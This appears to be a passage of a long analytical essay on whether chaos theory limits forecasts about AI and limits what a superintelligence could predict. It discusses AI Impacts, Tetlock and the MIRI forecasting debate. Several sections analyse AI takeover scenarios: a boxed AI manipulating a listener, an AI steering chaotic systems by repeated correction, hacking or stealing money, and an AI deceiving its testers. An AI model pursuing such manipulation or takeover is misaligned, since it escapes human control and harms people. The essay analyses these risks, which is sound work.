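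Small events do matter in a looser sense, but they change some features of the future and not others. Klaas tells how Henry Stimson went sightseeing in Kyoto with his wife in 1926. In 1945, as Secretary of War, Stimson persuaded President Truman to take Kyoto off the list of targets for the atomic bomb, and Hiroshima was hit instead. Three days later, a second bomber went on to Nagasaki because of haze over Kokura. The holiday and the haze determined which people died, but not whether the United States would have an atomic bomb in the summer of 1945. Someone who knew about the bomb programme in the spring of 1945 could not have named the two cities, but could have said that an atomic bomb would probably fall on some Japanese city within the year.

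Discoveries often work in a similar way. Klaas mentions in passing that Alfred Russel Wallace hit on evolution by natural selection around the same time as Charles Darwin. If Darwin had drowned on his voyage, the theory would have had a different name and probably appeared in a different book, but biologists would not have had to wait very long for it. Markets can also counteract a disturbance. In the early 1980s, some observers predicted that the greatest triumphs of OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, were behind it, because high prices would lead people to conserve oil and look for other energy sources. In 2005, Tetlock noted that they had been right so far.

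On the other hand, if the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 really caused the First World War, one small event changed a very large total. Small early events can also have lasting effects when a technology wins because it got ahead early rather than because it was the best. Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and fell out three years later, and a different quarrel might well have left different companies in the lead today. It probably would not have made much difference to how much computing power the world devotes to AI, because many other buyers wanted the same chips. But if AI systems speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of fading. The first step of the argument is therefore plausible for the question of who gets there first, weaker for the overall pace, and unproven in the strict mathematical sense for either.

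### Does sensitive dependence rule out every forecast?

If AI development is chaotic in the strict sense, nobody can forecast its exact trajectory for long. The argument wrongly infers from this that nobody can predict the system at all. Long-run frequencies and averages can stay stable while individual trajectories diverge. Yorke notes in a footnote that nobody can predict the temperature a year from now, but everybody can say that July in Texas will be hot. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) also allows that the statistics of a motion may be predictable where the motion is not.

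Another piece, AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, observes that after about ten days a weather simulation does worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. This comparison assumes that such a guess still has some predictive value.

Warburton's question about the next decade has the same weakness. Questions about the next decade are not always harder than questions about the next fortnight. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Oxford on a given day two weeks from now, but Oxford will almost certainly have more daylight in June 2036 than in December. One failed forecast is also weak evidence against forecasting in general. Halpern (2026), in *The Fluttering Chaos of the Butterfly Effect*, remarks that people who plan a picnic on a sunny forecast and get rained on don't dismiss meteorology as useless guessing, because they understand that its forecasts are probabilities.

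None of this proves that good forecasts of AI exist. Meteorologists can get reliable odds from climate records because the records are long and the climate changes slowly. AI has short records and changes fast, so its forecasters must find reliable odds some other way, and may fail. If they do, it would be because they lack records or a good model, rather than because of chaos.

### How far away is the horizon?

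Scientists have estimated how far ahead the weather can be forecast by measuring how quickly two nearly identical runs of a model diverge. Nobody has done anything like this for AI. Doing so would require either a second AI industry for comparison or a model of the existing one good enough for its errors to grow at a realistic rate.

Without that number, the third step is a guess. Suppose the error in today's picture of AI is a sixteenth of the error that would make a forecast useless. It then has to double four times to reach that level. If errors double every three months, the horizon is one year away, and if they double every two years, it is eight years away. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, 32 months before the end of 2027, so their forecast reached well past a one-year horizon but stayed well within an eight-year one.

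*AI 2027* would also fall within Yorke's horizon of ten years. He supports this figure by saying he knows of nobody who predicted the immense new reserves of natural gas that have since replaced a lot of coal. This is a fair warning about surprises, but he does not derive the ten years from any measured rate of error growth, and a single missed discovery is not enough to establish such a rate.

A chaotic system can still be predictable far into the future. The solar system is chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is about five million years, so an error of one kilometre would grow by only about two centimetres over a century. Astronomers can therefore predict eclipses decades ahead, whereas forecasts of cloud cover are good for perhaps a week. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, gives the example of an eclipse due in August. People had known about it for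 a long time, but they would not know until shortly before whether clouds would hide it.

Questions about AI probably differ just as widely in how far ahead they can be forecast. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini has published about 30 yes-or-no questions about what AI systems will be able to do over the next few years. He asks readers to give a probability for each, so that those who turn out wrong can see whether they were confidently wrong or just guessing. It may well be impossible for anyone to forecast which company will have the highest-scoring model on a particular Tuesday two years from now, but it is far easier to forecast whether the world will be using more computing power for AI by then than it uses today. Assigning one horizon to "the future of AI" overlooks this difference.

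### If forecasts are worthless, what is left?

People who conclude that nobody can forecast AI usually go on to make forecasts of their own. Allen Frances, a psychiatrist, writes in Psychiatric Times' *Does The 400 Year History Of AI Predict Its Future?* (2025) that it is "really impossible to make predictions about AI's future" because its progress is so fast and strange and humans lack control over it. He then admits to being "an apocalyptic", meaning someone who takes seriously the risk that AI will wipe out humanity, and elsewhere calls it a very dangerous bet to sell AI short. Novella says that no one knows how likely *AI 2027* is, then calls it unlikely but each of its basic elements plausible. Hinton told CNN that people who put a probability on an AI catastrophe are "really just making a wild guess", but his own guess is 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us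 all* (2026).

People who say AI cannot be forecast still have to make decisions that depend on what they expect. In the Hacker News thread, a 35-year-old asked whether the prospect of human-level AI made it pointless to save for a pension or start a family. Someone who answers "carry on as usual" is forecasting that AI will leave the next thirty years normal enough for a pension to be useful.

The same goes for the more general view that nothing much will change. If chaos makes it worthless to say that AI will transform the economy by 2035, it makes it equally worthless to say that AI won't. People sometimes move from "nobody can know whether AI is dangerous" to "so there is no need to worry", which treats an unknown probability as if it were zero. True ignorance would not support zero. Someone who really knew nothing about a yes-or-no question might say 50%, which for human extinction would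 be far more alarming than Hinton's figure. (That number isn't neutral either, since it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. With utopia, extinction and business as usual as the three options, the know-nothing answer for extinction drops to a third.)

Predicting that the current trend will continue sounds as modest as predicting no change. The two predictions are about the same for a quantity that stays roughly level, but not for AI. Gartner projects that AI infrastructure spending will rise by more than $800 billion in 2027. A planner who distrusts that projection and reuses the 2026 figure is still making a forecast, one that is lower by that amount. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, notes that the experts in Tetlock's large study of political forecasts did worse than simple statistical models that extrapolated recent trends. Tetlock's best-known evidence against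 expert forecasters is therefore also evidence that some forecasts, including simple ones, beat others, which could not be true if all forecasts were worthless.

### One tornado or a climate?

A defender of the argument can grant nearly all of this and still reasonably reply that stable statistics don't predict single events. Two Earths that differ by one butterfly will have about the same number of tornadoes over several centuries, which is useful to an insurance company but not to someone who wants to know about one particular tornado. What matters most about AI may also be a single event, such as the first time that people lose control of a system more capable than they are. If that can happen only once, it has no long-run frequency, and the stable statistics of chaotic systems would not help anyone forecast it.

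Published estimates of the risk give this reply some support. According to Axios, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* asks readers to imagine a roomful of cardiologists with the same training and the same scans whose estimates of one patient's risk of heart failure run from 0.1% to 99%. Nobody would take this for an ordinary disagreement among experts. The comparison is a little unfair, because the cardiologists are all answering one question, while "doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Still, different definitions can hardly account for a gap as wide as the one between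 Yampolskiy and LeCun.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why such numbers are so hard to estimate. One method is to count similar past events, but nothing that has happened is similar enough to extinction through AI. Another is to deduce the probability from a theory, as astronomers do when they calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, but there is no such theory of AI.

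This objection is serious, but it has nothing to do with chaos, since it would hold even in a world where small errors always died out. The atmosphere is chaotic, yet forecasters regularly give useful odds for events in it that happen only once, such as a 66% chance of rain next Wednesday. They can do this because they have a good model and a long record of checking it, while forecasters of the one decisive AI event have neither.

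Forecasters can partly make up for this by answering many different questions. Each election or coup happens only once, but if a forecaster has been well calibrated on many unrelated events, that is some reason to take their next 20% seriously, and a better reason when the new question resembles the old ones. Dan Mayland's 40% for a Millennium Prize Problem answers a question much like those superforecasters have answered before, with a deadline and an agreed way of settling the answer. No forecaster could have built up a record on anything close to human extinction.

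A little arithmetic shows what the missing cases would have done. Suppose that Clara thinks an event has a 1% chance and holds this view as firmly as if she had seen 100 cases, one of which turned out yes. David thinks the chance is 50%, but only as firmly as if he had seen two cases, one of them a yes. They then watch 1,000 further cases, of which 200 turn out yes. Clara's estimate is now

(1 + 200)/(100 + 1,000) = 18.3%

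and David's is

(1 + 200)/(2 + 1,000) = 20.1%

Their estimates started far apart, and the evidence has brought them together. With no cases to observe, the estimates could stay at 1% and 50% indefinitely.

Indirect evidence can help, though less reliably. Suppose an AI system deceives its testers, and Clara and David agree that this is twice as likely if a disaster is coming as if it is not. Clara should then move from 1% to about 2%, and David from 50% to 67%. Seven independent findings of the same strength would take Clara to 56% and David to 99%. But this works only if they agree on how much each finding counts, and people who disagree about AI risk usually disagree about that too. The forum post *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* accepts this reasoning and generally favours putting numbers on uncertainty, but concludes that for unprecedented catastrophes the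 numbers are not "canonical", meaning roughly that nothing singles out one of them as correct.

Forecasters can predict the conditions that make an event likely better than they can predict the event itself. Several days before a tornado, meteorologists cannot say which town it will strike, but they can often tell which region will have the unstable air and changing winds that tornadoes need. Klaas recommends a similar approach to forecasting societies. He borrows a model by the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld, in which grains of sand fall one at a time onto a pile. Nobody can say which grain will start an avalanche, but a pile near its limit is more likely to collapse than a low one. In late 2010 a vegetable vendor set himself on fire in Tunisia and sparked uprisings across the region. Klaas thinks the same act in Norway would be unlikely to bring down a regime, because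 Norwegian society is further from its limit.

Forecasters can track conditions that bear on the risk of an AI disaster, including how much computing power developers have, what their systems can do in tests, how much of the research those systems carry out and how well people can monitor them. They can put odds on each of these for a few years ahead and later check how accurate they were. These forecasts don't give the date of a disaster or show that there will be one, but people can use them to see whether the conditions that would worry them are getting closer, which is often what they need to know to act.

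They can also split the event into steps, which is how Marcus attacks *AI 2027*. Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, supposes that its darker ending needs eight things to happen on schedule, gives each of them a 5% chance, and treats them as independent. The chance that all eight happen is then

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

or about four in a hundred billion. Marcus says that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid. But the steps are surely not independent. A world in which AI systems have become excellent at AI research by the first date is a world in which the later breakthroughs are also more likely. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the answer is 0.04%, which is ten million times higher. It is also the probability of one particular story, and people could lose control of AI in other ways. Splitting up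 the event has not produced a reliable number here. It has shown exactly where two people would have to disagree to end up ten million times apart, and they can go and look for evidence on that.

Part of the original argument still holds. In *AI 2027*, one fictional AI system arrives in January 2027, a better one about three months later and a superhuman researcher in September. Even somebody who finds the general direction convincing has little reason to trust the months, or the order of events in Washington and Beijing, because small accidents disturb such details first. Nor can anybody test a probability for a single catastrophe by waiting for the result. If the catastrophe came, there might be nobody left to score the forecast. If it never came, a forecast of 10% would get an excellent Brier score, but so would many forecasts with less evidence behind them.

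Such a shaky number can still be useful for some decisions. A precaution that costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $1 trillion loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 20% can therefore agree to buy it, while someone who puts it at 0.01% would refuse. If the precaution costs $100 billion, the threshold rises to 10%, and the choice depends on whose estimate one believes. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to object to governments basing this second kind of decision on somebody's estimate.

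## Chaos as a limit on what an advanced AI could predict

According to one argument, chaos limits what any intelligence can predict, however great it is. On this view, some of the schemes that people fear from a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, would fail because it couldn't predict enough. People easily confuse this argument with the one about what anyone can predict about AI.

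### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for AI Impacts, works through the example of a flat, frictionless pinball table. Three round disks stand in a triangle near the top. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm. The player wants the ball to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball arrives a tiny distance d to one side of where the player aimed. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets a surface that is tilted slightly differently, by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, just as turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by two. The ball then travels at least L to the next disk, by which time the error is at least

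(2L/R) × d = 5d

Every further bounce multiplies it by at least five again. Here is what happens to an error that starts at the width of an atom:

| Bounces | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 11 | 5 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After the twelfth bounce the error grows larger than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the centre of the next disk may miss it. More intelligence doesn't improve the prediction, because the rules are already simple and fully known. Better equipment helps only a little, as the horizon formula shows. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, about three bounces can be predicted, and making the launcher a million times more accurate adds fewer than nine bounces.

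Heninger says that quantum mechanics rules out knowing the ball's position more finely than an atom's width, but this is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. By the same arithmetic, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a forecast of about 22 bounces for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second. In practice, the jiggling of atoms in the ball and the disks would limit the forecast to fewer bounces, and even 22 would be a low limit.

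### From pinball to people

The pinball essay belongs to a wider investigation in which AI Impacts compares three games. Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so an AI can't play it better than people can. Chess left plenty of room to improve on human skill, and computers have been better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, neither a person nor an AI can plan the next move if the ball will bounce more than a few times first. A superintelligence would therefore have little advantage over people at tasks that are too hard for either to do well.

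AI Impacts applies this limit to a story that circulates among people who worry about AI. In the story, an AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events, too intricate for any human to follow, that ends with somebody building machines that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such plans ridiculous because something in the chain will interact with a chaotic system. It admits that it has never found the story in writing and that few people's views depend on it.

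The human brain is a more important case. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments on everything from single neurons to whole brains. In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at a retina. At low rates, every flash produced the same response. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. Recordings of whole brains during epileptic seizures clearly show chaos, with uncertainty doubling in less than about half a second. For normal brain activity, researchers disagree about whether the recordings show chaos or noise.

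AI Impacts infers that wherever a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy of it would stop matching the original within about a second. If so, a superintelligence could not choose its words by testing them on a simulation of the listener. Rules of thumb about how people behave might predict anything further ahead better than the simulation would, much as climate records are a better guide than a detailed weather model after ten days.

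This limit protects people from manipulation less than it may seem to. Con artists rely on rules of thumb about what people tend to fall for, not on simulations of neurons. Those rules are statistical forecasts, which chaos often does not prevent. One reader of AI Impacts' introduction to the project objected that people are already very easy to manipulate and that many humans are good at it. AI Impacts suggested looking at the most effective brainwashing people have managed as a clue to how far manipulation can go, but had not done so.

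It also argued that chaos makes it harder, perhaps impossible, to emulate a whole brain on a computer, so anyone who expected AGI mainly because brains can be copied should be less confident. This matters little for current AI systems, which learn from data rather than copying a brain.

AI Impacts acknowledges limits to its investigation. Many systems that people care about have so many variables that it is hard to prove they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes design the chaos out, as road planners try to do with traffic, and some chaotic systems can be steered. AI Impacts adds that a superintelligence might be better than people at working out a system's statistics, even where nobody can predict its exact course. Statistical prediction would fail for systems whose statistics themselves shift unpredictably, and for systems that can settle into quite different kinds of behaviour depending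 on how they start.

### How much foresight does extra intelligence buy?

Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, a conference paper published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), puts numbers on how slowly foresight grows. It imagines an object whose position in metres changes once a second by the rule

x → x² − 1.9

which is the logistic map with a multiplier of about 3.93, in different units. If the starting position is wrong by the width of an atom, the forecast holds for 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more accurately extends this to 74 seconds. Even at the Planck length, below which Guinn says no measurement is possible, the forecast reaches only about three times as far as it did at the start. For one case of three bodies moving under gravity, the same improvement takes the forecast from half an hour to nearly three hours.

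Guinn's other argument applies even without chaos. In chess, the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move, so looking a little further ahead takes far more computation. Guinn had the program Stockfish choose moves in 100 half-played games, and compared its choices with the three best moves from a search of 17 billion positions. Once a search had covered about half a million positions, each doubling changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. Stockfish was no more likely to find one of the three best moves when it searched a billion positions than when it searched eight million.

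Guinn concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. The chess experiment is weak evidence for this because it only compares a program with the same program searching for longer. A different program may evaluate positions better. Guinn acknowledges that AlphaZero, which learned chess with a neural network, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, but argues that neural networks also stop improving, however much data and processing they get. AI progress since 2020 has not supported this claim.

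The paper also concedes that small advantages can be decisive. Guinn estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time (twice in a 40-move game), and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a related argument in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They accept that somebody may build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but doubt that it would defeat people helped by powerful AIs with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing software. They ask the reader to imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

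Barak and Edelman expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage. Forecasting errors grow the further ahead anyone looks, until even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence would therefore help an engineer a lot, but would help someone setting strategy for the next decade much less. They cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests as evidence. Doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7, the heads of large companies 6.7, and mayors 6.2, yet the company heads earned about three times as much as the doctors.

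AI Impacts partly accepts this argument but would revise it to consider how chaotic the subject is, as well as how far ahead one looks. It adds that good rules of thumb are hard to find, so the best possible strategist may still need great intelligence, even if the benefits diminish. The Swedish figures might only mean that companies trade some intelligence for charisma when they choose a chief executive. The figures also compare people with other people, which makes them a weak basis for conclusions about a machine far outside the human range. AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete successfully with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

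Another part of Barak and Edelman's argument was that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, had achieved little outside games and similarly simple settings. That was fair in 2022 but is now out of date.

### Prediction versus control

In all these arguments, an intelligence is judged largely by how far ahead it can predict, but an agent that can act as well as observe does not always need long-range predictions.

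In the logistic map with a multiplier of 4, a number at exactly 0.75 stays there, but any small deviation from 0.75 doubles at each step. Someone who can only measure the number, to within 0.0001, will lose track of it after about a dozen steps. If they can also nudge it, they can measure the deviation at every step and push the number back by that amount. This leaves a deviation of at most 0.0001, the measurement error, which doubles to at most 0.0002 by the next step, when they correct it again. With nudges of no more than about 0.0003, they can hold the number next to 0.75 for a million steps. They don't need a big push to get it there, because a chaotic trajectory will come that close by itself within a few thousand steps on average.

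Control of this kind also works outside mathematics. SciTechDaily reports that researchers used machine learning to build a virtual replica of a chaotic electronic circuit, then used the replica to predict and control the circuit.

The same idea applies to planning. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, modeled a decision-maker who must keep adjusting to a changing environment and found that short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones. The American Economic Association's summary contrasts this with a farmer who chooses a crop at the start of the season and can't change it two months later. The farmer needs a good long-range forecast, but a planner who can revise the plan every month can manage with a series of short-range ones.

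Controlling a chaotic system, however, requires corrections that come faster than the errors grow and that act on whatever the chaos is amplifying. AI Impacts notes that steering the weather would require adjusting the inputs daily. Controlling a brain completely might require intervening more than once a second and, if the brain amplifies the motion of single atoms, doing so with atomic precision inside the skull. An agent that loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. The story of the altered tone of voice therefore remains implausible, because the AI speaks once and then relies on everything going to plan. It becomes less implausible if the AI can keep talking to people and change its approach when something goes wrong.

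An agent can also avoid chaotic situations. Heninger anticipates the objection that some people are much better at pinball than others. He explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores well and brings it back, so they hardly ever need to know where it would go after 12 bounces between the disks. This largely undermines the inference from limited prediction to limited skill. The calculation limits how long anyone can forecast the ball's motion between the disks, but not the score, because a good player can collect points elsewhere on the table. People similarly put roofs on their houses instead of trying to forecast every shower.

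Finally, an agent in a contest needs only an advantage over its opponents. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but on a wheel with a single zero it keeps an average of 2.7% of what players stake. After 10,000 equal bets on red or black, the casino has a more than 99% chance of being ahead. Chaos limits both sides, so it gives people no special protection. Another reader of the AI Impacts introduction imagined an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart people working together, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal. It would not be omniscient, but it would be far more capable than humanity is today.

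Human beings have reached the moon and wiped out smallpox in a chaotic world, so unpredictability alone does not stop an intelligence from achieving much. Anyone arguing that a superintelligence could do little more than people can would have to show that people have already found nearly all of the world's useful regularities, and chaos theory does not imply that they have.

### What this means for forecasts of AI

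If chaos prevents even a superintelligence from foreseeing the details of the future, people can't forecast such details about AI either, just as a person with the same measurements can't predict the thirteenth bounce. But the pinball calculation concerns the path of one ball, and somebody who launches many balls can predict quite a lot about them. With disks of the size Heninger chose, about 27% of the balls still bouncing between them after the first few bounces will survive each further bounce. Out of 10,000 such balls, about 2,700 will make one more bounce, 710 two more and 190 three more, though nobody, however intelligent, can say in advance which 190.

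Many AI forecasts are of this aggregate kind, and a limit on predicting single trajectories doesn't show whether people can make them well. On questions where chaos leaves only the base rate, someone who knows the base rate can already forecast about as well as a superintelligence could.

### What this means for estimates of danger

Other people conclude that there is less to fear. A short post on the Lifeboat Foundation's site (2025) takes the AI Impacts work to imply that warnings like Eliezer Yudkowsky's, that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, may misdescribe the risk. The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* (2020) goes further. It argues that the universe is unpredictable beyond a certain level of detail, so an AI would eventually be unable to improve its predictions, and therefore "there is no risk of a runaway AI". The article then qualifies this conclusion and advises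 playing safe.

The limits that chaos places on prediction would make AI safe only if an AI had to see far ahead to be dangerous. Some scenarios do require that, and chaos is a good reason to find them less likely. But an AI that breaks into computers or steals money finds out quickly whether each step has worked, and can try something else if it hasn't. Generals have seized countries without being able to forecast the weather a month ahead. Barak and Edelman, who are about as sceptical of AI takeover as anyone discussed here, still consider the use of AI for war and repression a real danger. They also want people to use AI systems with short-term goals to secure computers against attack, which would make little sense if unpredictability were enough protection.

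How far chaos should lower an estimate of danger therefore depends on how much of the estimate comes from intricate long-range schemes. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and such schemes account for a quarter of that. If chaos rules out all of them, and the AI would not try anything else instead, the estimate falls to 7.5%. If they had accounted for nine tenths of the estimate, it would fall to 1%.

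Chaos can also make an AI more dangerous. An AI that can't foresee all the consequences of its actions may cause a disaster it never planned, and the people who build and supervise it can't foresee all those consequences either.

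## Chaos as an excuse for not being scored

People who think nobody can forecast AI at least try not to make forecasts. Others make forecasts, often confident ones, and bring up chaos only when somebody wants to check them. When a forecast turns out wrong, they may say that a small accident changed everything. They may predict the final outcome but decline to predict anything that happens before it, or refuse to put a number on their view on the grounds that nobody can know. Chaos gives each of these excuses some support, but usually not enough to justify it.

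### "I was almost right"

In 1998 Philip Tetlock published two studies of experts on world politics under the subtitle "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". The studies examined close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history almost went another way.

In one study, Tetlock asked experts on history and international affairs how far they accepted certain general theories. One theory was that states join forces against any state that threatens to become too powerful, which implies that Hitler was bound to fail. He then showed the experts counterfactuals that conflicted with the theories, such as the claim that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept attacking British airbases and radar stations. The experts judged whether the change could have happened, whether it would have had the stated result, and whether that result would have altered world history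 much. Those who held a theory were more sceptical on all three questions. They seldom denied that the small change was possible, and more often replied that it would have made little difference in the long run.

In the other study, Tetlock collected experts' predictions, waited until the outcomes were known, and went back to the experts. Those who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years tended to say that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Some who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue said it could easily have continued without two exceptional leaders, de Klerk and Mandela. Tetlock also asked the experts to rate, on a scale up to 9, how sound their reading of the basic forces had been. Depending on the subject, the average rating was 6.5 to 7.6 among those who had been right and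 6.3 to 7.1 among those who had been wrong.

Experts with a high need for closure, meaning a preference for simple and settled explanations, were the most inclined to doubt that accidents could redirect history when this threatened a theory, and the most inclined to believe it when it excused a failed forecast. These positions are inconsistent, because how chaotic world politics is does not depend on whether chaos helps the expert's case.

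Any of these excuses may be true, and Tetlock did not conclude that they are all dishonest. In a related 1999 paper, he found that experts who strongly defended a failed forecast tended not to lower their confidence, while those who offered little defence did. This looks like experts protecting their reputations, but it would also happen if some of them had good excuses, because a good excuse is a reason not to change one's mind.

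Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* has a longer list of defences. In a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, Steve LeCompte counts seven. Here they are with invented examples about AI, and with what the forecaster could have done beforehand to make each one fair:

| Defence | How it might sound | What would make it fair |
|---|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "I only meant if spending kept rising" | State the condition in the forecast |
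| Outside shock | "A blockade cut off the supply of chips" | Allow for shocks in the odds |
| Almost right | "It missed the pass mark by one point" | Ask about several pass marks |
| Off on timing | "It will still happen, just later" | Ask about several deadlines |
| Hopelessly unpredictable | "Nobody could have known" | Give odds near the base rate |
| The right mistake | "Better to warn too loudly than too quietly" | Keep the odds apart from the advice |
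| Bad luck | "The one-in-ten case came up" | Make many forecasts |

Tetlock called experts who explain most things by one big idea hedgehogs, and those who draw on many ideas foxes. LeCompte reports that when a forecast failed, hedgehogs changed their opinions by only 19% of the amount required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Foxes made 59% of the required change. If a failed forecast should lower someone's confidence from 80% to 40%, the typical hedgehog would stop at about 72% and the typical fox at about 56%. After a success, hedgehogs moved by 80% of the required amount and foxes by 60%, so foxes responded about equally to success and failure.

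Hedgehogs were also more likely to see the distant past as inevitable and the recent past, when they had been making forecasts, as full of accidents. Chaos theory gives no reason to think accidents are more common in periods when experts are making forecasts.

### Why accidents belong in the odds

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of ten events, and five of them happen. On the Brier score, where lower is better, each hit scores 0.01 and each miss 0.81, so she averages 0.41. If she had said 50% every time, she would have scored 0.25. She blames each miss on a small accident. She may be right, but if accidents can upset half of her forecasts, 90% was too high. Anyone who believes in the butterfly effect has a reason to give more cautious odds before the event.

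Ignoring accidents can be expensive even for someone with real insight. Imagine that she always identifies the outcome that the large forces favour, and that accidents reverse it 30% of the time. If she says 70%, she will score 0.21 on average. If she says 90%, she will score

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

which is no better than knowing nothing.

Bad luck is not a convincing explanation for five misses either. If the ten events were independent and each had a 90% chance of happening, five or fewer would happen in only about one in 600 such sets. Bad luck is a much better excuse if all ten events depended on one thing, such as a government's decision about chip exports, because one unlikely outcome could then cause all the misses. A record of forecasts on unrelated subjects would show whether this dependence was the cause.

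She might instead ask for partial credit. Suppose the judges accept that all five misses were close calls and count each as half an event. Her score improves from 0.41 to 0.085, and she beats someone who said 50% throughout, who gets 0.125 under the same rule. But if small accidents could have turned her misses into hits, they could also have turned her hits into misses, just as Lorenz's butterfly is as likely to prevent a tornado as to cause one. If the judges count all ten events as halves, she scores 0.16 and the person who said 50% scores zero. The difference between them is 0.16, the same as it was without partial credit.

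Tetlock tried giving the forecasters in his data credit for near misses. According to LeCompte's review, this helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap between them and the foxes. The hedgehogs also tended to deny their rivals the same defence.

A close call can still be informative. The 1991 coup attempt was evidence that Soviet hardliners had some power, and a forecaster could reasonably use it in the next forecast. Thinking about close calls may also help before the outcome is known. In a 2001 paper, Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow had experts go through the Cuban missile crisis day by day and estimate the chance of a violent end. Experts who first considered how events could have gone differently thought violence remained possible for longer. But people who imagine many detailed scenarios tend to give each one so much weight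 that the probabilities add up to more than 100%.

### Predicting the end but not the path

A forecaster who predicts only the final outcome has no failed predictions to explain before then. Eliezer Yudkowsky's critics accuse him of doing this. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. On 29 May 2024, MIRI published a plan to persuade the world to stop building ever more capable AI, and a long argument followed in the comments on the forum LessWrong.

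Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded the company Mechanize, started the exchange with a comment under MIRI's post. He wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused development, whereas he put it below 20%. He complained that they rarely made new predictions about events before the disaster, so nobody could test their view. He described Yudkowsky's answer as "predicting endpoints is easier than predicting intermediate points" and called it a cop-out, because forecasting usually gets harder further ahead.

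One commenter replied that people can make reasonable predictions of the climate in 2100 even though they can't predict the weather two months ahead, and called this answer pretty standard.

Barnett thought this confused two comparisons. Climate forecasts are easier than weather forecasts because they concern averages. The example would support Yudkowsky only if the climate of 2100 were easier to predict than the climate of 2040, or the weather in ten days easier to predict than the weather in three. Barnett said neither was true.

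Another commenter added that forecasts of the climate in 2100 almost always come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and would look very suspicious if they didn't. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before then, though perhaps not what colour it is. People who predicted that Covid-19 would infect millions within five months also had figures for the second month. It is unreasonable to expect a theory of how things will end to predict everything, but fair to expect some earlier predictions about the things it deals with.

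Barnett agreed that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict than the points on the way, but he had not seen Yudkowsky give a reasonable defence of this idea for AI doom. The first commenter offered a climate example, the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of ocean currents that includes the Gulf Stream. By the commenter's rough figures, it will collapse before 2095, most likely around the middle of the century. The chance that it has collapsed by 2100 is then over 95%, while the chance that it is still running in 2040 is about 60%. A forecaster who reports these probabilities can expect a Brier score of about 0.05 for the later date and 0.24 for the earlier one. The 2040 forecast is less certain, but the commenter could still give a probability for it.

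### When the end really is easier to predict

The same commenter gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour, because its chance of surviving that long is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

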